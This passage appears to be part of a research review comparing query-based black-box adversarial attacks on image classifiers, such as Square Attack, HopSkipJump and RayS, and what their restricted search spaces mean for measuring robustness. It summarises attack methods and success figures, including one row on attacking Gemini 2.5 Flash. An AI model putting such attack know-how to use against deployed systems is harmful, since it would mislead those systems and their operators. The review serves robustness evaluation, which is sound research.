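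Square Attack also beat two attacks that use fixed low-resolution or low-frequency spaces. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05 on Inception v3, it failed on 0.3% of images, compared with 3.4% for the bandit attack. With an L2 budget of 5, it failed on 7.1%, compared with 35.5% for the cosine version of SimBA. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the search space, because the attacks differ in other ways. SimBA, for instance, can't undo a poor earlier step.

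In the L2 test on Inception v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries per successful attack and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But on the images where all the compared attacks succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

### Which attacks lead now

*Back in Black* (2021) groups attacks from 20 papers by what the attacker knows and compiles their results. This makes it easier to see which results are comparable, but comparing the attacks under equal conditions requires new experiments.

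*BlackboxBench* ran 29 query-based attacks in a shared codebase, with up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. MCG led the score-based attacks, followed closely by P-RGF, and CISA led the label-only attacks. All three use reference models. P-RGF, which searches the full space, ranked above Subspace Attack.

Andriushchenko and colleagues object that query counts leave out the computation needed to train reference models, which is particularly large on ImageNet. Among attacks that don't use reference models, Square Attack and SignHunter each performed best in their category of score-based attacks, and RayS performed best among label-only attacks that use random search. All three start with large blocks and move to smaller ones.

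Attacks in fixed subspaces did less well against defences. In targeted L-infinity tests, QEBA, PSBA and a third HopSkipJump variant succeeded on about 40% of images, while RayS succeeded on more than 70%. However, QEBA and PSBA reduced distortion quickly on an undefended ResNet-50, so the ranking depends on the task.

The result also depends on the budget. With an L-infinity budget of 1/255, MCG and Square Attack tied at 31%, but at 32/255 every score-based attack except NES reached 100%. The benchmark tests dimensionality by shrinking the images themselves, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker searches a subspace of a full-sized image.

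More recent papers mostly favour attacks that can still reach the whole space. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, search all directions from the original image for the one with the shortest distance to the decision boundary. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the gradient at a position predicted from the current direction and momentum from earlier steps. A second version, PARS-OPT, adds gradients from reference models to the random directions used in this estimate. The two attacks beat 13 other label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper's review of the field includes QEBA and Triangle Attack, a low-frequency method.

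Other papers name different leading attacks. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) calls CGBA the state of the art among label-only attacks. CGBA searches along a curve in a two-dimensional plane but chooses a new plane each time, so it isn't limited to one small subspace. For untargeted L-infinity attacks, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) names ADBA as the leading attack. ADBA keeps RayS's order of search but saves queries by comparing two directions at a time instead of measuring the distance to the boundary along each one.

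*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues against searching only the outputs of an image generator, because this severely limits the attacker's choice of directions. The paper seeks a way to avoid this limit.

The attacker's access to the model can matter more than the choice of search space. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), strong score-based attacks may need only dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

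### The main comparisons

In this table, the arrows run from the baseline to the restricted or structured attack.

| Study | Restriction | Baseline | Outside information | Measure | Result | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Low frequencies | Same attack, full space | None in white-box tests | Success rate | Better mainly on defended ImageNet models | Longer runs |
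| Garcia and colleagues | 16 × 16 patterns | HopSkipJump | None | Success curve, defended ImageNet model | 0.34 → 0.78 | Random subspace |
| Li and colleagues' QEBA | Low frequencies | HopSkipJump | None | Success within 20,000 queries | 28% → 66% | Random subspace |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | None, but square patches | Scattered pixels | None | Average queries | 401 → 73 | Squares on a fixed grid |
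| Cui and colleagues | Leading gradient directions | Standard universal attack | None beyond white-box access | Labels changed, CIFAR-10 | 59.9% → 74.9% | Tuned full-space gradient attack |
| Yan and colleagues | Reference gradients | Tiled bandit attack | Reference models, restricted attack only | Mean queries, ImageNet | 887 → 462 | Full-space attack with the same models |
| Liu and colleagues | Decoded noise | HopSkipJump | Reference model and images, restricted attack only | Median L2, vision transformer | 1.63 → 1.07 | Low-frequency noise |
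| Lord and colleagues | Span of class-score gradients | P-RGF, full space | Same reference model for both | Median queries, VGG-16 | 48 → 44 | Random subspace |
| Kwak and colleagues | High-attention regions | Random regions | Same models for both | Success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.2% → 49% | Regions with the largest gradients |

The two studies that gave both attacks the same outside models reported the smallest gains, and Lord and colleagues' result reversed on ResNet-50. In Yan's and Liu's comparisons, only the restricted attack had a reference model, so part of its gain may come from the extra information.

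### Consequences for robustness testing

Researchers often report a model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack. Any attack can miss adversarial examples, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value.

A restricted attack can make this bound very loose. On Garcia and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the 4 × 4 version of HopSkipJump failed on 53% of images, while the full-space version succeeded on all of them. A tester who ran only the 4 × 4 version would report substantial robustness for a network that had none. Such an attack may stall only because its subspace has no more useful patterns.

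A full-space attack with too few queries can be just as misleading. On the adversarially trained ImageNet network, full-space HopSkipJump scored less than half as well as the 16 × 16 version, so a tester who ran only the full-space attack could easily overestimate robustness. Full-space transfer attacks also made the competition defences in Sharma and colleagues' study look stronger than they were.

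An attack with full access to gradients can still overestimate a network's robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, using an L2 budget of 2.5. Its robust accuracy was 69.2% under one run of PGD, 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4% under Square Attack with 10,000 queries. The network's gradients were of little use to PGD, a problem known as gradient masking. Restricting PGD to a subspace might not solve this, because the attack would still follow a projection of the same gradients.

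*RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, uses such disagreements as a warning. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs several attacks in turn, each on the inputs for which the earlier attacks failed. AutoAttack alerts the tester if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the white-box result.

Restricted attacks can be useful additions to a robustness test, even if they look weaker on their own. Suppose that a full-space attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images and a low-frequency attack fools it on 40, including 15 that the first attack missed. Together they fool it on 75, so robust accuracy is at most 25%. The tester should give both attacks the same perturbation budget and count an image as robust only if every attack fails.

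Plotting success against queries helps to interpret the failures. If the curve is still rising when the queries run out, the attack needs more queries. A flat curve suggests that the attack has stalled, and the tester can widen the subspace or try another method.

Raising the perturbation budget can also help show whether an attack fails because it is weak or because the model is robust. At a budget of 32/255 in *BlackboxBench*, NES succeeded on only 79% of images, while all the other score-based attacks reached 100%, so NES's failures on the remaining 21% are not evidence that the model was robust.
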